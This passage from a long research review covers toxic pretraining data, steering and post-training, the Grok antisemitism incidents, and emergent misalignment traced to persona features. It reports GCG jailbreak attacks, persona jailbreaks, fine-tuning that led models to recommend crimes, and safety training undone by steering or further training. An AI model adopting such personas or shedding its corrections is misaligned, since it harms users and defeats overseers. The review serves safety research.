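| Removes scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Removes scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Removes scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Removes scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Removes the least toxic text | 92% | +1.7 |

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the losses may come from having less training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% helped, while removing the most toxic 5% hurt slightly. Heavier toxicity filtering also made models worse at recognising toxic text, and removing the least toxic text produced the best recognition on every test collection.

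These results are limited evidence for keeping forum text, because the toxic documents often came from elsewhere. Books were the most toxic part of the Pile, a large mixed corpus that Longpre and colleagues also studied, and among the best written. Removing the books reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition of toxicity by 1.3%. Removing the Pile's social text, about 1% of the corpus, barely changed either (+0.4% and +0.1%). So the harm from filtering may have come largely from losing novels and varied web pages. Neither study tested a transgressive forum on its own.

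### How rare concepts get tangled

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They argue that developers should judge training data by how the model behaves after correction, and that a model may need to learn toxicity thoroughly before anyone can remove it cleanly.

The argument starts from how models store concepts. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has to represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, medicine, pushing the model away from toxicity will also disturb what it writes about medicine.

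Li and colleagues measure this with entanglement, the largest overlap between one feature's direction and any other:

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other features j

Each v is a direction of length one, so the product is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The bars remove the minus sign, because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as identical ones do. Reducing one concept's entanglement can increase that of others. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move until they coincide at right angles to the third, the third's entanglement drops to 0 and theirs rises to 1.

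Some entanglement is unavoidable. With N directions in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the highest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M))

Squaring the overlap of every direction with every direction, itself included, gives an N-by-N table. Because the directions share only M dimensions, the entries add up to at least N²/M. The N entries that compare a direction with itself equal 1, so the other N(N − 1) entries add up to at least N²/M − N. Dividing that sum by N(N − 1) gives a minimum for the average squared overlap. The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average, so the square root of this minimum is a lower bound on the largest overlap. For three directions in a plane the bound is 0.5, as in the example. For N = 12 and M = 4, it is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Strictly, this is a lower bound for the most entangled feature, though Li and colleagues also use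 it as a lower bound for the average.

The toy experiment trained a language model with only four internal dimensions on sequences from three repeating patterns over the same four symbols. Each pattern produces four different sequences, which makes twelve features. The experiment made one pattern rarer than the others, varied how rare, and trained the model ten times on each mixture.

When the pattern was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the average of the other features, about 0.8. That average is well above the 0.43 floor, so even common features overlapped considerably. Li and colleagues compare toxicity in a filtered corpus to the rare pattern. If the comparison holds, adding toxic text should give toxicity a direction that overlaps less with other features.

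### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

To test this on a more realistic model, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on C4 mixed with the /pol/ archive. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the training data grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points.

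Adding 4chan text had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Averages over eight other tests stayed at 51–52%. Recognition of toxic text improved steadily, as expected from Longpre and colleagues' results.

Li and colleagues then examined the models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. If a probe can separate toxic from harmless text with a straight dividing line, the activations hold that distinction in an accessible form. The researchers used 8,960 machine-generated texts from the ToxiGen collection that people had labeled as toxic or not. They trained a separate probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, and tested it on texts left out of its training.

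On average, probes on the 25% model were about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model, a small but statistically clear difference. The increase was more noticeable among the heads with the most accurate probes, which matter most for correction. Li and colleagues also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 25% model. This is weak evidence because the result depends on which words one counts as toxic.

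"When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B. The formula requires the directions of all the other features, and nobody knows how many features a real language model has. The improvement in the probes is consistent with the entanglement theory, but also with a simpler explanation, that a model that has read more abuse is better at recognizing it.

### Correcting the models

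Li and colleagues used the probes to steer the model. They picked the 30 heads whose probes were most accurate and, while the model wrote, shifted those heads' activations in the direction that leads from toxic to harmless text. They used weak, medium and strong shifts. Steering doesn't change the model's trained parameters, so anyone running the model can switch the steering off.

They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Gehman and colleagues' *RealToxicityPrompts*, and used Perspective to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. To see how much the correction degraded the models, they measured each model's loss on ordinary web text.

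| Model and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

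Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts. With weak steering, it was less toxic. On ToxiGen, the clean model scored 36.30 and the 10% model 16.25, and steering raised the loss of both by a small amount, 0.03. Beyond 10%, the steered models became more toxic again but stayed less toxic than the clean one.

Stronger steering did more damage to the 10% model than to the clean model. At full strength, the 10% model's loss rose by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the 10% model typically gave the right next token about 46% less probability than before steering, and the clean model about 24% less. This does not fit the theory well, since a cleaner direction should reduce the damage from steering.

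It is fairer to compare models with similar loss after steering, such as the clean model with strong steering (2.88) and the 10% model with medium steering (2.85). The 10% model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.19 against 19.82, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.28 against 13.33. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen, so the steering direction may fit that kind of text especially well. With light steering, the 10% model did better on both sets, but by much less on RealToxicityPrompts.

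Developers rarely use steering to correct a finished model, so the results for ordinary post-training are more important. Li and colleagues tried a written instruction to be respectful, fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and preference training with a method called DPO, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers.

| Correction | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
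|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Written instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |

Fine-tuning gave the 10% model a final score only slightly better than the clean model's. It removed more toxicity from the 10% model, but that model had started out more toxic. Preference training produced a much larger gain, more than halving the score on RealToxicityPrompts, with almost the same loss for both models (2.71 and 2.73). The preference training result is the most persuasive in the paper because it uses a standard method and doesn't rely on a direction learned from one of the test collections.

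The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for odd strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack worked on about 80% of 200 prompts for both models. With strong steering, it worked on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. That difference is 15 prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

### How far the result carries

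Li and colleagues say that they give a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data. The experiment supports something narrower, for several reasons.

The models were very weak, scoring about 32% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. They were also trained on little text by modern standards. A larger model trained on trillions of tokens may learn to understand toxicity well from the small amount that gets through any filter, in which case adding 4chan data would help little. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from scraps quoted in English documents.

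The 10% figure is also hard to apply to a larger corpus. It was roughly 2 billion tokens in Li and colleagues' mixture, but it would be 300 billion in a corpus of three trillion tokens, the size of Dolma. That is about 45 times the whole /pol/ archive, by the earlier estimate of its length. Developers may already have enough toxic text if the benefit depends on the amount, but they couldn't get enough from /pol/ alone if it depends on the share. Li and colleagues varied the amount and the share together, and they advise developers to find the right figure by experiment.

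Another problem is that the amount of C4 stayed the same, so every model trained on 4chan was also trained on more text in total. Li and colleagues checked MMLU on models with equal totals, but they did not run this check for toxicity. Some of the gain might also come from informal, conversational writing of any kind. A model trained on C4 plus the same amount of harmless forum text, such as gardening posts, could have shown this, but they did not train one.

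Finally, Perspective supplied every toxicity score. Welbl and colleagues' raters found that its high scores become unreliable after strong correction, so the difference between 8.19 and 2.63 may mean little to a human reader. Low scores can mislead too. Heavily steered models, whose predictions had deteriorated according to the loss figures, may write vague or broken text that Perspective is unlikely to flag. Polite hostility would also tend to score low.

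### What later experiments found

No later study described here repeats the 4chan experiment with a larger model. Several test related ideas, and they point in different directions.

The closest support comes from Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026). *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, over twenty times as much text as Li and colleagues used. One model was trained only on text that a filter had passed as safe. The others were also trained on harmful pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger, and on conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request. This extra material was added from the start of training, after 20% of training, or after 60%.

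With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text went along with harmful prompts most often. The safest models by this measure were those trained with the rewritten material introduced after 20% or 60% of training. General ability hardly differed, with average scores between 35.6% and 37.2%. Sam and colleagues say this fits the findings of Li and colleagues. The result supports the idea that a model should know about harm, but the useful material came with explanations and model refusals, which a raw /pol/ thread lacks.

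Rathi and Radford found a case where removing text from the training data made models easier to correct. They removed medical text from a corpus, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. One version of the filter dropped whole documents, and another hid only the medical words and phrases. They then taught the models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones.

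The effect of filtering depended on whether it removed phrases or whole documents. The model trained without the medical phrases refused about twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered model, and it rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed generalised badly and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford argue that this need not contradict the toxicity results. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect words it has never learned. But toxic text uses ordinary words in a hostile way, and a filtered model will have seen nearly all of those words in other settings. To test this explanation, they checked whether the filtered models could tell neurology from infectious disease, two fields within the removed subject, and the models struggled. Forum irony is harder still, because a joke and a threat can use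 the same words on the same board. If the explanation is right, a model that has read little forum text might still detect that a post comes from a rough forum, but be unable to tell whether it is a joke or a threat.

Other results favour removal. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. The method reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with models trained without it, and up to three times compared with correction methods that include DPO. Because these figures compare methods of reducing toxicity, they don't show whether a model trained on more toxic text would have responded better to DPO, as Li and colleagues' model did.

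*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes a control that Li and colleagues' experiment lacked. BabyLMs are small models trained on about as much language as a child hears. In the paper's training corpus, 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting them clearly reduced the models' bias against social groups and slightly harmed their general performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less. The performance loss therefore came from having less text, and the extra drop in bias came from removing the toxic sentences. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences slightly improved performance but reduced bias only a little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

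These studies measure bias, toxic wording and compliance with harmful requests. A model could improve on one of these while getting worse on another, so a developer would need to know which matters for the product.

### Corrected but still there

Even where training on 4chan text makes a model easier to correct, the correction may not remove anything from it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues of DPO's effects inside a model. The components that promote toxic output survived the training, but the model learned small adjustments across many of its parts that kept its activations out of the regions where those components take effect. Li and colleagues reason that if post-training can't erase a model's knowledge of toxicity, that knowledge might as well be good, and they cite the same study as part of their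 motivation.

The same finding is also a reason for caution, because the correction can be reversed. Li and colleagues note that Lee's team overrode the protection by shifting the activations, and that Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless further training can undo much of a model's safety training. Without steering, Li and colleagues' 10% 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.50 on ToxiGen against 41.40. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can make sure the correction stays in place, but someone who publishes the model's parameters, as Kilcher did, can't.

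Li and colleagues did not test how well their corrected models held up after further training. Sam and colleagues trained their own models briefly on school mathematics and then repeated the safety tests. With ordinary sampling, the models given rewritten harmful material starting 20% of the way through pretraining held up best. The same test on models pretrained on raw forum text would show whether the benefit of easier correction lasts.

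### One label for the whole board

Li and colleagues used 4chan posts as the "toxic data" in their experiment. They describe the archive as almost completely toxic, although Perspective flagged only 37% of its posts, and some of those were in-group insults. The rest includes arguments about elections, running jokes and plain conversation. A model that trains on all of this learns a register in which hostile and friendly posts look much alike, and nothing in the experiment required it to tell them apart.

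The steering direction could make a model handle jokes worse. It comes from ToxiGen, whose labels separate hostile from harmless statements about minority groups, which is a better basis than a list of swear words. But HateBERT was trained on the same dataset, and it flagged much of the harmless queer slang in Veloso and colleagues' study. If the probes make similar errors, steering would push a model away from friendly slang as well as abuse, and scores from Perspective, which makes some of the same mistakes, would show this as an improvement.

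Researchers could start with existing collections. They could give the corrected models Veloso and colleagues' harmless sentences and see whether the models still continue them in the same friendly voice. They could then ask the models to sort Metin and Keküllüoğlu's sarcastic entries into hateful and harmless, ideally with an Olmo model trained on Turkish text. A more direct test would be to divide forum threads by how participants took the posts, train one model on the friendly threads and another on the hostile ones, and correct both in the same way. If the model trained on friendly threads were just as easy to correct, the benefit would have come from learning the register, and developers could get it without training on abuse.

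## What brings the style out in a finished assistant?

An instruction or a small amount of further training can bring the style out, even if it doesn't mention forums or jokes. In July 2025, a public chatbot posted neo-Nazi memes, which its developer attributed to a few old lines in its instructions. In laboratory tests the same year, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and the model then recommended robbing a bank. The two cases may be related, because this kind of training strengthens some of the internal features in GPT-4o that also respond when a user tells the model to play a villain or a sarcastic assistant.

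### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X, formerly Twitter, can tag it in a thread, and it replies with a public post. On 8 July 2025 it began praising Hitler, sometimes without provocation, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

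NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a thread in which Grok matched a woman in a screenshot to an apparently unrelated X account, then wrote "every damn time" about the account's surname, Steinberg. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) identifies the phrase as an antisemitic meme that people post in response to Jewish surnames. Like the triple parentheses on /pol/, the phrase implies an accusation without stating it.

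Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and Grok later described the "MechaHitler" name as "pure satire". That excuse might be true or false when a forum poster gives it, but from a chatbot it is only more generated text and reveals little about what caused the earlier posts. The same applies to Grok's remark in a chat with reporters, included in CNN's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes*, that its sources included 4chan.

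xAI's own explanation is more useful. The company said that an update on the evening of 7 July had accidentally restored an outdated set of instructions, which affected how the bot interpreted posts on X. The update was live for 16 hours. By testing the instructions, xAI identified three lines that had caused the trouble. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to work out the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

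According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused to join in.

In Ashby, a bot with these instructions would answer a thread of mock demands about Millbrook with another mock demand, and a sincere thread with something that sounded sincere. It could do both by copying the thread's tone, without working out whether the demands were sincere.

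### Did the model matter?

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a statement that Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* reproduces. Several outside researchers instead pointed to the text on which xAI had trained the model.

Morrow and Eadicicco interviewed two researchers for the CNN article *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, argued that a model can only talk about conspiracy theories if it has trained on them, and gave 4chan as a possible source. Jesse Glass, a researcher at Decide AI, thought Grok had trained disproportionately on such text. Neither had direct knowledge of xAI's methods. Beacken and Becker (2025), in *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch—It Reflects X*, similarly argue that Grok did not invent its antisemitic language,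 because the same tropes were already circulating on X and elsewhere online.

Solomon Messing of New York University made the strongest case that a faulty instruction was not the whole cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he says that a change in training would explain the posts better than one line in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. But Messing was speaking before xAI published its explanation, and he was discussing a different line from the one xAI described. The line he discussed, in the public system prompt, encouraged politically incorrect claims that Grok could back up, but it did not instruct Grok to copy anyone's tone.

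xAI and the researchers could both be right, because they are explaining different things. xAI's claim concerns what changed on 7 July. The researchers' claim concerns where the words came from. The three lines that xAI published mention neither Hitler nor Jewish surnames, so Grok must have got that material somewhere else.

In May 2025, Grok inserted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and other unrelated topics. Informed Comment (2025), a commentary site, reports that researchers reproduced this behaviour by prefacing their prompts with instructions to treat those claims as true. Those instructions contained the propaganda, whereas the July lines specified only a manner of speaking, so the content had to come from the model or its surroundings.

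The style had at least three possible sources. It could have come from the training text, from the thread the model was reading, or from memes the bot found by searching the web. Users had filled some threads with extremist remarks. Later that month, xAI said that its next model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme (quoted in Willison 2025, a programmer's blog).

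Changing one thing at a time would separate these sources.

| Change | If the memes disappear, they depended on |
|---|---|
| Remove the three lines | The instructions |
| Replace the thread with neutral posts | The users' own words |
| Switch off web search | Pages found during the conversation |
| Use a model pretrained without such text | Pretraining |

xAI's statement describes only the first of these tests. Removing the lines can show that the posts depended on them. It can't show that any model would have written the same posts after reading them.

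The last test is expensive, but small models would be a reasonable stand-in. Li and colleagues' models, trained with and without 4chan posts, could be given the same assistant training and then xAI's three lines. If only the models trained on 4chan answered with the board's memes, that would support Riedl and Glass. Giving the lines to other companies' chatbots would be cheaper, but the results would be harder to interpret because those chatbots differ in both pretraining and post-training.

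This evidence can't establish what happened inside Grok without more information from xAI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that the company publishes its system prompts but little about its training data or alignment methods. The training data included X posts, and in June 2025 Musk asked users for "politically incorrect" facts to train on. Czopek found that the replies included the claim that second-hand smoke does not exist.

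### Vulgar on request

The problem recurred in 2026, this time when users asked for the style directly. In March, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) reported that X users had begun asking Grok for "vulgar" comments and that it responded with profane, racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026) adds that Grok posted about the Hillsborough and Heysel stadium disasters and that Liverpool FC complained.

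Grok falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died, according to Carroll's *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026). Members of Parliament questioned X's head of government affairs about the posts, and Sky News said X was investigating them, according to Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026).

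"Vulgar" refers to crude language, but the replies also contained racism and a false accusation. The model may associate crude language with hostile content, though some users may have named the targets or asked for the abuse themselves. One could test this by asking for vulgar comments on harmless subjects, such as a late bus, and counting how often the replies still express hostility toward a group.

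In August 2026, Grok produced false accusations against Musk and a call for an assassination, then attributed them to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads. This could plausibly happen to a bot that reads public threads, but Grok's own explanation is weak evidence that it did.

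Other chatbots are trained on the same web and do better on some measures. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, compared how well six chatbots detect antisemitism and other extremism. *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (Swindle, 2026) reports that Grok came last and Anthropic's Claude first. The ranking compares finished products, so it can't show whether instructions, pretraining or post-training made the difference. Detecting antisemitism is also a different skill from refraining from it.

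### From bad advice to bank robbery

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on a narrow task. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow set of bad examples to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment.

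Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect does not depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor.

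Wang and colleagues then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the replies for malicious intent and for promoting illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the eight subjects made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

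Training on subtly wrong advice made models slightly more misaligned than training on obviously wrong advice, but the obviously wrong advice led to more satirical or absurd answers. The grading rules classed these answers as "incoherent", so they did not count towards the misalignment score.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before it answers, for wrong answers in four subjects. In its reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or an "edgy persona". A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than 6,000 written answers, so they suspect the training drew on something the model already had.

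### Finding a character among two million features

To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations (its internal lists of numbers) into parts that people can try to interpret. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions and approximates each list as a sum of a few of them:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction (called a feature), and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training pushes the sum towards the original numbers while keeping almost every f at zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. One open autoencoder for Meta's Llama model has about 131,000 features and allows 64 to be active at a time.

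The features come without names, so researchers interpret each one by finding the texts in which it is strongest and describing what those texts have in common. If those texts sound like a particular kind of character, the feature is a persona feature.

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its pretraining data. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after the bad training and ranked the features by how much their activation had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment.

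| Feature | Texts that activate it most |
|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters |
| Sarcastic advice | Long satirical passages recommending reckless schemes |
| Sarcasm/satire | Sarcasm in reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic question-and-answer banter |
| "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
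| Understatement | Fiction that plays down something significant |
| Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and experiences |

The other three features respond to fiction and first-person storytelling. Six of the ten therefore relate to sarcasm, three directly and three more loosely.

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed their misalignment. The toxic persona feature made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while the sarcasm/satire feature did increase them.

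The sarcasm features may explain the satirical answers. Confident advice never to see a doctor is unusual in sincere text and common in satire, so a model trained to predict thousands of such answers can do so partly by strengthening whatever it uses for satire. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in the "sarcasm in fiction" feature than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and absurd answers were most sensitive to steering with that feature. A joke without a "/s" tag can have the opposite effect and teach a model to give wrong answers in earnest. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model had treated the bad advice as satire or as sincere, and they describe the evidence linking particular features to particular behaviours as suggestive.

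Instructions activate these features too. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, the three main sarcasm features were strongest on requests to act as a sarcastic assistant. The toxic persona feature responded strongly to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that told the model to adopt a persona. This is the best evidence here that instructions and fine-tuning act on the same learned features. It comes from GPT-4o, so it supports the researchers' view of Grok only by analogy.

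Wang and colleagues interpreted the features using public web text and chats, which differ from GPT-4o's training data. Researchers choose names such as "toxic persona" to summarize a few strong examples. None of the ten features is specific to the joking on forums like 4chan, although the one for comic banter comes close.

Further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment from the insecure-code training. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while misaligned answers did not appear until 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

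### Mockery without a topic

If these features come from pretraining, some kinds of web text should activate them strongly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such text using four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

Researchers trained two copies of each of four models, one on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security and the other on good answers about the same subject. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes that come from the subject. Training on the harmful answers produced misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35%. In all four models, features for sarcasm, jailbreaks, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment.

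Vetter and colleagues then steered with 126 features that looked relevant, and 25 of them made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, from Gemma 3, activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had changed almost never had this effect.

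To find documents matching each of 23 features, the researchers ranked a million pages from Dolma 3's web text, spread evenly over 24 topics, by how strongly they activated the feature. Villain features matched fandom pages and other texts about dark characters. Sarcasm features matched pages that varied widely in subject but shared a tone of irony, mockery and cynical criticism. For some features, no single topic made up more than 10% of the top documents. Many of the matching pages were blogs and opinion posts about politics or moral questions.

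Removing a few notorious forums would therefore leave much of this material in place. But the method shows only which documents activate a feature, not which ones the model learned it from. The developers of these four models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used Dolma 3 as a substitute.

They also tested whether training on the matching documents would cause emergent misalignment. For three features, they chose 1,000 high-scoring documents, had a language model write a question to go with each one, and had another clean up the formatting while keeping the human author's content and tone. As a second version, a language model used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The results for Gemma 3 were:

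| Training answers | Misaligned | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, reformatted | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Written by a model from the same documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Written by a model from random documents | 3.96% | Comparable |

The 4.58% was the highest rate for human-written documents in any of the three models tested, and about a third of the answers were incoherent. The synthetic answers caused more misalignment and fewer incoherent answers. Synthetic answers from random documents caused less misalignment than those from selected documents, so the topics mattered as well as the format. Across all the models and settings in this comparison, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times higher with the selected documents than with random ones.

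Wang and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

This doesn't show that human-written forum text is harmless. Blog posts make odd answers to questions, and the poor fit may have confused the models before they could learn anything about the posts' character. Vetter and colleagues also didn't separate the effect of the synthetic answers' format from that of their machine-written wording, which would require people to write answers in the same format. The two Gemma features they used for this test were the evil assistant and one that responded to rhetoric that rallies people to a cause, and neither was a sarcasm feature. The test therefore provides little evidence about the effects of training on a thousand pages of mockery.

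### Swearing and toilet humour

Two people posted informal experiments online in 2025 that used something closer to transgressive humour. Both trained models on answers that broke a social taboo but contained no harmful advice.

The first experiment tested profanity. The experimenter had one model write answers on topics drawn from Wikipedia titles, then had a second model rewrite them with frequent swearing while keeping the facts. Two models checked the rewritten answers and rejected any that added hostility or speculation, which left about 2,000. The experimenter trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the profane answers and another on the plain originals, then asked both the standard questions used to test for emergent misalignment.

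The first problem was that the language model judging the answers marked profane ones down even when they were harmless. The experimenter switched to a different judge and told it to ignore profanity, but some of the bias remained. For instance, when a user said they were bored, the profane model swore at them and then offered to help them out of their rut, and the judge gave this 0 out of 100. Toxicity classifiers often misclassify friendly rudeness in the same way.

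The experimenter therefore read the 75 answers that the judge had rated worst. Ten were clearly malicious and two were only selfish. In one of the worst, the model asked the user to track down a woman who had left it. Many of the other answers were blunt or proposed radical left-wing policies, such as extreme redistribution of wealth. The experimenter thought they all sounded like they came from the kind of person who swears a lot. The copy trained on plain answers gave no malicious answers.

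The second experiment, done in an afternoon, used Claude to write 200 harmless but scatological answers to everyday questions, such as naming dog mess as something you might see on a pavement. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave rare harmful replies, including a wish to hack government systems and a suggestion to mix household cleaning products, which can create toxic fumes.

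After readers asked for a control, the author trained another copy on normal answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful replies. However, the original model's loss started at about 6 on the scatological answers, compared with 3 on the normal ones, so training on the scatological answers had to change the model more. A reader then rewrote the answers to include mystical remarks about the oneness of all things. The loss on these started even higher, at about 7, but training on them produced less misalignment. The size of the change is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

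Both results are fragile. In the first, one person judged the answers and relatives spot-checked ten of those judgments. The second shows a small average effect, measured by another language model. A researcher commenting on it noted that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause misaligned answers 1–2% of the time. Still, the profanity experiment is the closest test here of what happens when an assistant learns a transgressive style without the hostility. The change was mostly in style, but the assistant also showed some malice.

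The larger studies have the same grading problem because they also use language models as judges. Vetter and colleagues defend this by citing a study in which a similar judge agreed with two human annotators on more than 90% of answers, but that figure may not apply to an assistant that has learned to tease.

### A borrowed character or a blurred one

The most developed explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that post-training picks out one of them as the assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) states this most fully, and compares talking to an AI assistant to talking to a character in a story that the model is writing. On this account, fine-tuning on bad examples shifts the model towards a character who would produce them. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their own results, fine-tuning attaches an existing persona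 to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers are an efficient way to specify that persona.

A simple way to express the idea is Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character)

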